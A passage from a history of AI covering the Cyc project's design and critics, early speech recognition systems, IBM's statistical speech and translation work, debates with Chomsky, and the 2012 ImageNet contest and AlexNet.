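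Some solvers for logical problems are fast on most of the problems people give them, even though their worst case is slow. But Brachman and Levesque's result still left designers to choose between an expressive language and complete reasoning. Many restricted their languages, and this led to knowledge graphs, among other things, which store only simple links such as "Paris – capital of – France". Lenat kept the expressive language and gave up completeness.

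### More than a thousand engines

To get speed back, Cyc's team stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a specialised engine for each. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a general engine would have to chain together dozens of statements that one place lies inside another, while a specialised engine works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Another engine recognises quadratic equations and applies the formula, and another balances chemical equations. When a question arrives, the fastest engine that can make progress runs and shares its result with the others. This repeats until they reach an answer or run out of time. Cyc had 20 of these engines in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

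The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. They noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. Around 2010 they switched it off, and according to Lenat the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc was designed so that people would supply the knowledge and a general engine would draw the conclusions. In practice, when Cyc was too slow at a new task, the engineers showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such a long route, and often built the answer into a new engine. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore applied to methods of reasoning as well as facts.

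### The Yale shooting problem and McDermott's critique

Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who had described his colleagues' worries about AI in 1984, had worked for years on the idea that logic could capture common sense. In 1986 he and Steve Hanks published a puzzle that helped change his mind. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and shoots at a person named Fred, and the question is whether Fred is dead.

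To answer, a program has to assume that things normally stay as they are, since nobody can list everything that waiting leaves unchanged. Logicians expressed this as a default of accepting as few unexplained changes as possible. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the only exception to the default is that Fred dies when the shot is fired. In another story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives. Both stories have one exception, so the logic supports only "Fred is dead or the gun became unloaded", which doesn't settle whether Fred is dead.

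McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) argued against Patrick Hayes's proposal that researchers write down everyday knowledge about the physical world as logical axioms before building any program to use them. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if a large share of everyday inferences are deductions, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, and he thought that few are. Inferring a likely disease from symptoms is not deduction, and neither is settling on a plan. The obvious repair was to extend logic with defaults, but the gun puzzle showed that researchers could not tell what such a logic would conclude until they worked it out, and they then adjusted it to give the answer they already wanted. McDermott concluded that nobody can judge a set of axioms apart from the program that reasons with them.

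Logicians did find ways to derive Fred's death. Yoav Shoham's method assumes that every change happens as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded until the shot. But if a parked car is missing in the morning, the same method implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a cleaner solution, but it requires a list of every action that affects a given fact. Such a list is easier to write for a warehouse robot than for daily life, where it has no obvious end.

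Part of this criticism does not apply to Cyc, because Lenat always wanted a program to go with the axioms, and Cyc's arguments for and against an answer are not strict deductions. But Cyc's preference for specific rules does not settle the gun puzzle, because neither story is more specific. Someone has to write another preference to settle it, and Cyc's growing collection of engines is roughly what one would expect from McDermott's argument.

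### Thirty million assertions

Liu (2025) pieced together Cyc's history from papers, interviews and archived web pages, including the predictions made along the way.

| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat and his colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | project just under way | 150 person-years of writing, complete by 1993 |
| 1989–90 | about 1 million | knowledge pump primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | about 1 million, re-entered in a new language | learning by reading within ten years |
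| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, as much as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | 15 million | pump 95% primed |
| 2022 | about 30 million | |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc". He meant that most of what remained to add was knowledge of particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine. The program still could not learn by reading.

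By then the project was on its way to a total of about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That works out at roughly $7 per assertion, and 60 assertions per person per working day. If Cyc's existing knowledge had made new knowledge much easier to add, the cost of each new assertion should have collapsed. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Many industries cut costs sevenfold over decades through practice alone, and the later assertions may have been easier to write, because a client's written business rules take less work to formalise than common sense.

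### Tests from outside

Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, published little, and outsiders rarely got to test the program. According to an account titled *CYC*, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 and found the program impressive as an experiment but unstable and immature.

The best public test was Project Halo, run in 2002 by Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company. Three teams had four months to turn 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook into a program that could answer unseen exam questions and explain its answers. Vulcan had privately meant to make the test hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses, but all three programs scored about as well as the median human test-taker.

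Cycorp's team drew on 14,000 existing Cyc concepts and added 1,000 new ones. A rival team from the company Ontoprise started from nothing, wrote 41 chemistry concepts and 345 axioms, and did about as well, so eighteen years of work on common sense gave Cyc no visible advantage. But the test was not a fair trial of common sense, because Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly for being self-contained. Cyc explained every answer it got right, and graders seldom found an error in the explanations, but they marked it down because trivial steps obscured the chemistry. A UT Austin research group on the third team took the result, in *Project Halo*, as proof that engineers can build such systems quickly with off-the-shelf technology.

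In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, explained why nobody had tested Cyc more broadly. He assumed that nearly all its assertions were true, because people had written them. It was harder to judge how much of common sense they covered, because no one has a list of common sense to compare them with. Cyc also had no single task on which it could be scored, and outsiders found it hard to use. Davis reported that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even specialists in knowledge representation commonly held this opinion. The only certain fact in its favour was that customers had funded it for thirty years.

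### Two verdicts

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Its known commercial uses, such as helping staff to query databases, are ordinary expert-system and data-integration work that Oracle and IBM also sell, and there is no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage. Liu also points out a tension in Lenat's position. Lenat held for decades that understanding language requires a large stock of common sense, and that a neural network could not acquire one from scratch. Yet in his last paper he hoped that language models would translate English into CycL, which was the one thing Cyc still needed in order to learn by reading.

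That last paper is also the main defence of Cyc. Lenat and Marcus present Cyc as the opposite of a language model because it can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact. Cycorp had long sold it on the same grounds, and *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), published by the company, criticises machine learning because it finds correlations, not causes, and cannot explain its results. Lenat and Marcus's best example comes from work with the Cleveland Clinic, where statistical analysis of patients' genomes produced many doubtful links between mutations and diseases. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis, and it implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. By Lenat's own figure,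 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in its database, which would be real evidence of reuse if the figure is right.

Lenat and Marcus conceded that chatbots were better than Cyc at conversation, breadth and speed, and proposed to join the two. Cyc would check a language model's statements and reject the false ones. It would also generate millions of obvious truths for training, such as that cats can breathe, which people seldom write down. The language model would translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the output looked right at first but had the date touching the object. They thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts. To improve the model's translations, Cyc would put assertions it already held or could infer into English, the model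 would translate them back into CycL, and the originals would serve as corrections. Lenat died a month after the paper appeared. Marcus, who remained an advocate of the general idea, wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Cyc was "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation", and that its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary.

### Short of resources or wrong in design?

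Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Cycorp had steady income for decades, and computers became thousands of times faster in that time. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total because coordination suffered. The project also passed its own thresholds. In 1991 Lenat expected that Cyc would learn more readily by reading than from its engineers once it had about 10 million facts. By 2022 it had three times as many. If the threshold can always be raised, nothing could count against the theory.

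The design had two weaknesses that more staff would not have fixed. Cyc needed a new engine whenever the existing ones were too slow. It also had to translate each English sentence into one exact logical statement in CycL before it could process it, and much of what people write, such as irony or a loose comparison, has no obvious translation of that kind.

Language models have done well on the test that Lenat favoured, the Winograd schema challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012. In a typical item, the reader must decide who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer switches from the councilmen to the demonstrators. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58%, where guessing gets about half. By 2019 a language model with some extra training reached about 90%.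 On WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of such items, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, against 94% for people. Developers now seldom report these scores for new models because there is little room for improvement, and Cycorp never published one.

Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern, among others, accepted that language models had defeated the challenge but denied that this proved the models had common sense. A model can sometimes pick the right answer from word associations, and test items leak into training text. In one of Lenat and Marcus's counterexamples, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. But such slips by a 2023 chatbot are weak evidence about its successors. The models' scores on the challenge are enough to refute Lenat's premise that a system cannot pick up broad common-sense knowledge without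 people first writing much of it down.

Cyc's premise was reasonable in 1984. Nobody then had trillions of words of digital text or the processors to train a network on them, whereas Cyc had most of the resources its own method required.

Part of Cyc survives in a much simpler form. Ramanathan Guha, who led the project with Lenat until the mid-1990s, helped create RDF, a standard for stating facts on the web as three-part links, and later Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label their content for search engines. Both can express only a small fraction of what CycL can, but computers process them quickly.

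## Speech recognition and translation: rules replaced by probabilities

While Lenat's team was writing down common sense by hand, researchers at IBM were counting words in text to estimate what people are likely to say. Statistical methods like this displaced hand-written rules in speech recognition during the 1980s and in translation research about twenty years later, both before deep learning arrived. Speech had always been hard to handle with rules because people run their words together, speakers pronounce the same word differently, and a program can seldom identify a sound with certainty.

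### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971 Newell and other scientists recommended a five-year speech programme with measurable targets to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA). By 1976 a system had to accept continuous speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a narrow task, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of the sentences. It also had to use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

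The two best programs came from Carnegie Mellon University. One was Hearsay-II, described by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. It had separate modules for syllables, words, grammar and so on. Each module had a condition and an action, like a rule in an expert system, and the modules communicated through a shared store called the blackboard. One module might post that a stretch of sound was either "till" or "tell", and another that a later stretch was "rings" or "brings", giving four possible phrases. A scheduler then ran whichever module seemed likely to make the most progress. The ratings that guided the scheduler were the weak point. The modules that worked directly from the sound proposed only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and they typically rated several wrong words above the right one.

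Bruce Lowerre's Harpy did most of its computing in advance. A compiler took 13 hours to merge the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words blur together into one network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network represented a permitted sentence in one particular pronunciation, and the program looked for the path that best matched the sound. At each step it extended the paths it was still considering and dropped those that scored too far below the best one. It ran fast when one path was clearly ahead, because few others remained, and it kept paths with similar scores until later sounds distinguished them. This method, called beam search, usually had to examine only about 3% of the nodes.

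| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech | Words the grammar allowed next, on average | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 | 184 |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 9% | 85 | 33 | 22 |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 26% | 85 | 46 | 22 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 | 124 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 | 54 |

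HWIM and the SDC system used much looser grammars, so their scores are of little use for comparing them with the others. Harpy and Hearsay-II did share a task, and Harpy was faster and more accurate, although Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences. Erman and colleagues gave three likely reasons for Harpy's advantage. It was efficient enough to keep unpromising paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the joins between words. It also took less computing to run, so Lowerre could test and tune it far more.

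Harpy won this contest because of its design, which put all of its knowledge into one structure and delayed its decisions. Data was not the reason, since people had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations too. Both design ideas came from Dragon, a program by Carnegie Mellon student James Baker that searched every path of a network with probabilities attached. Reddy, who led the university's speech work, reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, against 69% for the first Hearsay, but ran five to ten times slower. For Harpy, Lowerre dropped the probabilities and added the pruning. IBM hired Baker, and its speech group kept the probabilities.

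### The noisy channel

IBM began speech research in 1972 because its managers worried that computers might soon be powerful enough for every customer's needs, and speech recognition promised to use a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, was an information theorist and treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker has a string of words w in mind, the voice and microphone turn it into sound, and the receiver has to work out w from the sound.

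The program therefore looks for the w with the highest probability given the sound. By Bayes' rule, this probability is P(sound given w) × P(w) / P(sound). P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the program only needs to find the w that maximises P(sound given w) × P(w). According to Jelinek's (2009) *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the IBM group named the first factor the acoustic model and the second the language model. The split is useful because the language model can be estimated from text alone, without the expensive transcribed recordings that the acoustic model requires.

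To estimate P(w), the group used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. Suppose a recording could be either "the sky is cloudy" or "this guy is cloudy", which sound almost the same. With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation for the sky is:

P(the sky) × P(is, after "the sky") × P(cloudy, after "sky is") = 0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶

For the guy it is 0.0002 × 0.3 × 0.00001 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that the sound fits "this guy" slightly better.

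| Words | P(sound given words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is cloudy | 0.0002 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| This guy is cloudy | 0.0003 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

"The sky" is more than 1,600 times as probable, although the sound alone favoured "the guy". If the last word is "late", with a probability of 0.00001 after "sky is" and 0.01 after "guy is", "the guy" is 3,000 times as probable. Nobody had to write a rule about weather or punctuality. This partly answers Haugeland's complaint that a program cannot tell which facts are relevant, because the program can use the counts to find the relevant word if it is nearby. The counts don't help with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, where the clue about the microfilm is in the previous sentence.

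Most possible trigrams never occur in any given collection of text. If "sky is mauve" has a count of zero, the program can never recognise it, however clearly someone says it. Jelinek's group therefore estimated each word's probability as a weighted average of its frequency after the last two words, its frequency after the last word and its overall frequency. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "mauve" has a frequency of 0 after "sky is", 0.0001 after "is" and 0.00001 overall, its estimated probability is 0.00003 + 0.000001 = 0.000031 rather than zero.

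For the acoustic model, the group cut the recording into hundredths of a second and labelled each slice with one of 200 typical sounds. A pronunciation dictionary listed the basic sounds, or phones, of each word, such as T EI B L for "table". Each phone had a hidden Markov model, a small network of states with probabilities for producing each label and for moving between states. The model could match a drawn-out vowel by staying longer in one state. The program learned the probabilities from recordings. Since a phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, the group later modelled phones in threes. About 50 phones give 125,000 combinations, too many to estimate separately, so they grouped similar ones with decision trees, the technique Quinlan had used to learn rules.

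By 1984 the group had promised its managers a 5,000-word recogniser that kept pace with the speaker, and it delivered one. Users had to pause between words and train the program on their own voices. A 20,000-word version followed.

Three linguists joined the group at the start, and one of them, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar" for the language model, but never did. Jelinek and his colleagues remained convinced for years that a grammar-based model would beat trigrams, but their own attempts, such as adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, did not help. In *Statistical Methods*, Ney (2009), a German pioneer of the statistical approach, listed the small contribution of phonetics and linguistics among the lessons of thirty years of speech recognition. His list omits one exception, the pronunciation dictionary. It contained phonetic knowledge written down by people,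 and the recognisers depended on it.

### Translation as decoding

In 1987 the IBM group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F into English, the program treats F as a garbled version of an English sentence and looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F given E) × P(E). The translation model, P(F given E), favours English words that could have produced the French ones, and the language model, P(E), favours a sensible word order. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, tested how well a trigram model can order words. They shuffled the words within each of 38 English sentences of up to ten words and had the model choose the most probable arrangement. It restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of eight more.

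Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but researchers soon abandoned it on theoretical grounds. Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster, and Canada had supplied the text, because its law requires parliament's proceedings to be kept in both English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words in each language and matched three million pairs of sentences by length, about 99% of them correctly.

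The pairs do not show which word translates which. If people had marked the links, the program could simply count them, and if it knew the translation probabilities, it could work out the links. The solution is to start with a guess at the probabilities and improve the two in turn, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. Brown and three co-authors published a series of such models in 1993, and the simplest can be worked by hand on two pairs:

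- *la maison* / the house
- *la porte* / the door

There are three French words, so every English word starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of them. In the first pair, "the" and "house" are then equally good explanations of *la*, so each gets half a count for it, and each likewise gets half a count for *maison*. The second pair works the same way. Adding up the counts and dividing by each English word's total gives the new probabilities:

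| English word | Counts after one round | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | *la* 1, *maison* ½, *porte* ½ | *la* 50%, *maison* 25%, *porte* 25% |
| house | *la* ½, *maison* ½ | *la* 50%, *maison* 50% |
| door | *la* ½, *porte* ½ | *la* 50%, *porte* 50% |

"The" is now most likely to translate as *la*, because the two occur together in both pairs. In the next round, "house" gets two thirds of the count for *maison*, because its probability of translating as *maison* is 50%, compared with 25% for "the". That raises the probability for "house" and *maison* to 57%, while the probability for "the" and *la* rises to 60%. Both approach 100% with further rounds.

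The full model also learned how many French words each English word tends to produce and where they tend to go in the sentence. It found that "not" usually produces two (*ne* and *pas*). It gave *bravo* a 99% probability as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and it learned that one of the two "hears" usually produces nothing. A lexicographer might never think of translating "hear" as *bravo*, and the translation is wrong almost everywhere outside parliament, because the model learned only from parliamentary text.

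The first translation test used a vocabulary of 1,000 English words and 73 new French sentences from the same proceedings. The output matched the official translation for 5% of the sentences, and the team judged 48% of the translations reasonable. More than a third were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available" for a sentence about needing all the help one can get. Correcting the output still took about 60% fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch.

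When the group submitted its first results to a major conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

### A funder that wanted measured error

American research on speech and translation had a bad reputation with funders, mostly because of John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee whose report ended most US government funding for machine translation. In 1969 he wrote that speech recognition researchers behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. ARPA's speech programme boldly went against that view, and Reddy described it as one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Even so, the agency paid for no direct successor. One weakness was that the teams had used different tasks, speakers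 and recording conditions, which made comparing them extremely difficult, according to Erman and colleagues.

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding on different terms. Every group received the same training recordings and then transcribed the same unseen test recordings, and a government standards laboratory scored the results. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so one wrong and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give 20%. A manager could justify such a programme each year by showing that the error rate had fallen.

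The arrangement suited statistical methods well because a statistical model could be refitted automatically whenever new recordings arrived, while a team with hand-written rules had to go through the errors one at a time, as XCON's maintainers did. As Robert Mercer of IBM put it in 1985, "There is no data like more data." Good shared data was expensive, and Jelinek helped persuade DARPA to fund what became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which still distributes recordings and text.

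From 1992 the agency (again named ARPA from 1993) also tested translation. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, write that the tests were meant to measure, and so speed up, the progress of the research systems it funded. Of the three systems, IBM's Candide was statistical, Pangloss was knowledge-based, and Lingstat, from Baker's company Dragon Systems, mixed the two. Commercial rule-based systems were tested for comparison. Judges scored fluency (how well the English read) and adequacy (how much of the content of a professional translation came through) on scales from 0 to 1. Readers also answered multiple-choice questions about the translated passages.

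*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes the IBM entry. Candide's fluency score rose from 0.51 in 1992 to 0.58 in 1993, and its adequacy score from 0.58 to 0.67. Systran, a commercial system whose developers had been writing rules since the 1960s, read less smoothly in these tests but conveyed more of the content. This is roughly what one would expect from Candide's design, because its language model could learn from any English text, including 100 million words of news, while its translation model still worked almost word by word. By 1993, after six years' work, the statistical system had matched the rule-based one but not beaten it, and nobody had entered its word pairings by hand. People who corrected its drafts took only about 63% as long as they did translating unaided.

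By then, both camps were borrowing from each other. The IBM team had added a grammar that links distant words, which trigrams could not do, and Pangloss had acquired statistical components. Statistical systems pulled ahead in the following decade, when they learned to translate whole phrases and the web supplied far more parallel text. To handle a new pair of languages, a statistical system needed a large collection of translated documents rather than the linguists fluent in both languages that a rule-based system required. Google had used Systran but had moved to its own statistical system by 2007.

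### Chomsky's objections and Church's

Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the period, thought word statistics were the wrong kind of theory. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes his 1969 verdict that the "probability of a sentence" is an entirely useless notion, and adds that most experts in language processing and AI agreed. Chomsky's 1957 example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He argued that neither this sentence nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would treat them as equally remote, yet any speaker knows that only the first is grammatical. This is true of models that use raw counts, but not of those that smooth the counts to give unseen word sequences some probability. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it made the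 grammatical order about 200,000 times more probable.

Chomsky had a better argument about distance. In "The dog that chased the cats was hungry", the verb has to agree with "dog", but a trigram model predicts it from only the previous two words, "the cats", and so prefers "were". A longer window fails in the same way on longer sentences. A network like Harpy's can do better, because it can have separate paths for singular and plural subjects, however far away the verb is. But it has a fixed number of states, and English lets speakers put clauses inside clauses, as in "If either A or B, then C", where each "if" needs its "then" and each "either" its "or". Chomsky proved that no fixed number of states can keep track of unlimited nesting of this kind.

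The engineers accepted the proof but kept using statistical methods. Church, who helped revive those methods around 1990, explains why in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). Real text seldom nests clauses more than two or three deep, and attempts to handle the rare long-distance cases usually caused errors in more sentences than they corrected. The statistical researchers had wanted to work on the easier problems, the "low hanging fruit", and they kept finding more of them.

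But Church thought the statistical researchers had won too completely. They had asked for a small share of conference programs, and twenty years later their work filled nearly all of them. Textbooks had dropped Pierce, and students were not learning the limits of n-grams (trigrams and their shorter and longer equivalents). Church saw the field swinging between data and theory about every twenty years, and suggested that theory was due to return in the 2010s, though he admitted that he had drawn the pattern to make a point. His forecast was half right, since researchers did have to go beyond n-grams, but they did it with neural networks and much more data. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, again describe the field's history as a series of changing fashions.

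Another complaint is that statistical methods only moved the work from writing rules to preparing data. Saba's *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?* cites estimates that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time collecting and cleaning data. That may well be true, but the two kinds of work are not equivalent. IBM's parallel text was a by-product of Canadian law. The group commissioned sentences annotated with their grammatical structure from Lancaster University, where local housewives did the work under a woman who had left school early. The theory was that quantity mattered most and individual mistakes would cancel out, which mistakes in XCON's rules did not do.

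At MIT in 2011, Chomsky put the objection differently, saying that a model can predict text well without explaining anything about language. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied that accurate description is a large part of science and that language may be too irregular for a small set of rules. Their dispute is about the purpose of linguistics and has no bearing on which method translates better.

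### What survived, and what neural translation dropped

The statistical systems still used a good deal of hand-made knowledge, but in the form of data. The clearest example is the treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Linguists had long written grammars directly. Now they, or Lancaster's annotators, marked the structure of individual sentences, and a program worked out the rules and their probabilities. As with Quinlan's decision trees, people only had to judge individual cases. The University of Pennsylvania's treebank became the standard material for training and testing programs that analyse grammar.

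From about 2010, deep networks replaced earlier methods of scoring sounds in speech recognition. The first of these systems kept the hidden Markov models and pronunciation dictionaries of the older design. Later systems learned to convert recordings directly into letters or pieces of words, and most no longer need a dictionary.

Translation changed faster. In 2016 Google moved its service to a single neural network and reported that, for several major language pairs, human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average than in its phrase-based system. The network estimated the probability of the English directly from the French, without the noisy-channel formula, the separate language model, or the tables of word pairings, word counts and positions. Brown and colleagues had regretted that their model treated *va*, *vais* and *vont*, all forms of "go", as unrelated. A neural network represents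 words as lists of learned numbers, and related forms end up with similar lists.

Neural translation needed even more text than the phrase-based method it replaced. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found that the older method was still better with fewer than about 15 million words of training text. Researchers continued to train on the same parallel documents, compare systems on the same shared tests, and use beam search to choose the output, as Harpy had when it won in 1976.

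### From trigrams to today's language models

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probability of each word given all the words before it. Brown and colleagues gave this formula in 1990 but limited the history to one or two words, because no collection of text was large enough to estimate probabilities for longer histories by counting. They measured the result by perplexity, another term from IBM, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. On their 1,000-word task, looking back two words instead of one reduced perplexity from 78 to about 9.

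In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal replaced the table of counts with a neural network, which can give a sensible probability to a word sequence it has never seen if it has seen similar ones. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer for translation. This network can draw on every earlier word at once. OpenAI's GPT models, from 2018 on, used the same design to predict the next piece of a text. Current models can take hundreds of thousands of words into account, more than enough to connect a verb to a subject much earlier in the sentence.

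In Jelinek's formula, the language model was the easier part to train because it needed only plain text, but it could not translate without a second model trained on sentences paired with their translations. Today's language models can translate without that second model because their training text contains enough passages in several languages, and enough translations, that an English version is a probable continuation of a French sentence and a request to translate it.

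## Image recognition in 2012: data, graphics processors and industry money

Speech recognisers were already switching to deep networks when a network from the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. Within a year most competitors had adopted its method. No logic-based system was a serious contender. The method that lost was also statistical, and its weakness was a set of features that experts had designed by hand. Every team trained on the same pictures, which makes it easier to separate the effects of data, computing power and company money.

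### A million labelled photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues first published in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the ImageNet contest's own history, gives the total as 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 headings by August 2014. The headings come from WordNet, a dictionary that a group at Princeton University had been compiling by hand since the 1980s. It groups synonyms under one meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy, in which a beagle is a kind of hound and a hound is a kind of dog. So hand-written symbolic knowledge, much simpler than Cyc's, organised the data that made deep learning famous. The builders searched the web for pictures to fit each heading and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them.

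The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. It used 1,000 of the headings, with about 1.2 million pictures for training and 150,000 for testing. PASCAL, the contest it was modelled on, had 20 categories and 19,737 pictures in 2010. As in DARPA's speech trials, the organisers held back the answers to the test. Because each picture had one label but might show several objects, a program could name five categories and made an error only if the correct label was not among them. At first the organisers also used a score based on WordNet's hierarchy, which penalised mistaking one breed of dog for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. It ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler score, so they dropped it in 2012.

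### Designed features and a learned classifier

Teams led by the laboratories of NEC and Xerox won in 2010 and 2011. Their programs began by describing small patches of each picture with formulas such as SIFT, which the Canadian computer scientist David Lowe published in full in 2004. SIFT divides a patch into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each square, so the patch becomes 128 numbers. Lowe chose these measurements because they change little when an object is turned, farther away or in different light.

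The program then compared the patches with a set of typical patches and summarised the differences in one very long list of numbers for the whole picture, called a Fisher vector in Xerox's version. Finally, a support vector machine for each category multiplied every number in the list by a learned weight and added the results, much as the shop's program did with "refund" and "thanks".

The labelled pictures determined only the weights in that final step. People had chosen what to measure, and improving the measurements no longer helped much. The best error rate for systems of this kind was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the organisers changed some categories between contests.

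Some early vision programs reasoned from descriptions of objects that people had written. ACRONYM, which Rodney Brooks built at Stanford around 1980, used geometric models to look for aircraft in aerial photographs. Such programs never came close to recognizing a thousand kinds of everyday object. A rule for "cat" would have to start from the brightness of pixels, and no single pixel is much evidence of whether the picture contains a cat.

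### How a convolutional network computes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if it is in colour. A filter is a small grid of weights. In an operation called convolution, the program lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture.

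Suppose every row of a picture reads 0 0 9 9 9 0 0, which is a bright vertical stripe on a dark background, and every row of a 3 × 3 filter reads −1 0 1. Over the first three columns, each row gives 0 × (−1) + 0 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, so the three rows together give 27. Moving the filter one column at a time gives the rest:

| Columns under the filter | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
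| Sum of products | 27 | 27 | 0 | −27 | −27 |
| Output, with negatives set to zero | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the same filter with its signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |

The filter responds where the picture changes from dark to bright, which is the stripe's left edge. With its signs reversed, it responds to the right edge. A unit in the next layer can add the left-edge output at columns 1–3 to the right-edge output at columns 4–6 and subtract 27. For the stripe this gives 27 + 27 − 27 = 27, and for a picture with only one of the two edges it gives 0. The unit therefore detects stripes, and later layers can combine stripes and curves to detect eyes, wheels or lettering. In a real network, training sets the filters along with all the other weights.

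In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton argued that even ImageNet could not fully specify what objects look like, so a network also needed plenty of prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. People build prior knowledge into a convolutional network by assuming that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, so the network can use the same small filter across the whole picture. The first layer of the Toronto network has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in total. If each of its units had a separate weight for every number in the input, the layer would need around 40 billion.

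Kunihiko Fukushima had already built a layered network of this general kind in Japan around 1980. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Yann LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and applied neural networks to reading characters, and that American banks soon used the technique to process cheques.

### AlexNet

The Toronto network is usually called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, the doctoral student who wrote its code. It has eight trained layers, five of them convolutional, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It takes raw pixels as input, without SIFT or other designed features. Krizhevsky trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for video games. Going through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times took five to six days.

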